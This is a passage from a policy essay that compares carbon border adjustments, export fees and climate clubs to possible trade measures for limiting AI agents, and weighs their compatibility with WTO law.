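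Some countries may prefer to charge their own exporters. In *A voluntary export fee (VEF) on pollution*, Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag (2026) warn that CBAM could cost American businesses hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They propose that exporters instead pay the United States a fee that could fund cleaner American manufacturing. The EU's November rules seem to rule out credit for such a fee, because they recognise only mandatory carbon prices that cover domestic sales as well as exports. Still, the proposal shows how a credit can give foreign governments a reason to act. A state that limited AI agents could offer a similar incentive by exempting services from any country with an equivalent limit.

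Charges that fall only on foreigners are the hardest to defend under trade law. The Cato Institute's *Are Carbon Border Adjustments a Dream Climate Policy or Protectionist Nightmare* argues that an import charge with no matching domestic tax is a protectionist tariff. A state could answer this objection by holding domestic and foreign firms to the same limit on AI agents. It would still be treating identical sets of accounts differently because of how firms had produced them, which is sensitive in trade law. World Trade Organization rules on services allow exceptions for measures needed to protect human life or public order, but the state would have to show that its limit was necessary and wasn't a disguised trade barrier.

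Nordhaus thinks his uniform tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and he would rather amend the law than interpret it loosely. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) tries to design a club that complies with existing rules. The club would allow lower tariffs and a later deadline for developing countries with low emissions, but not for the largest emitters. An AI club could similarly distinguish between countries that only use agents and the few that develop the most capable ones.
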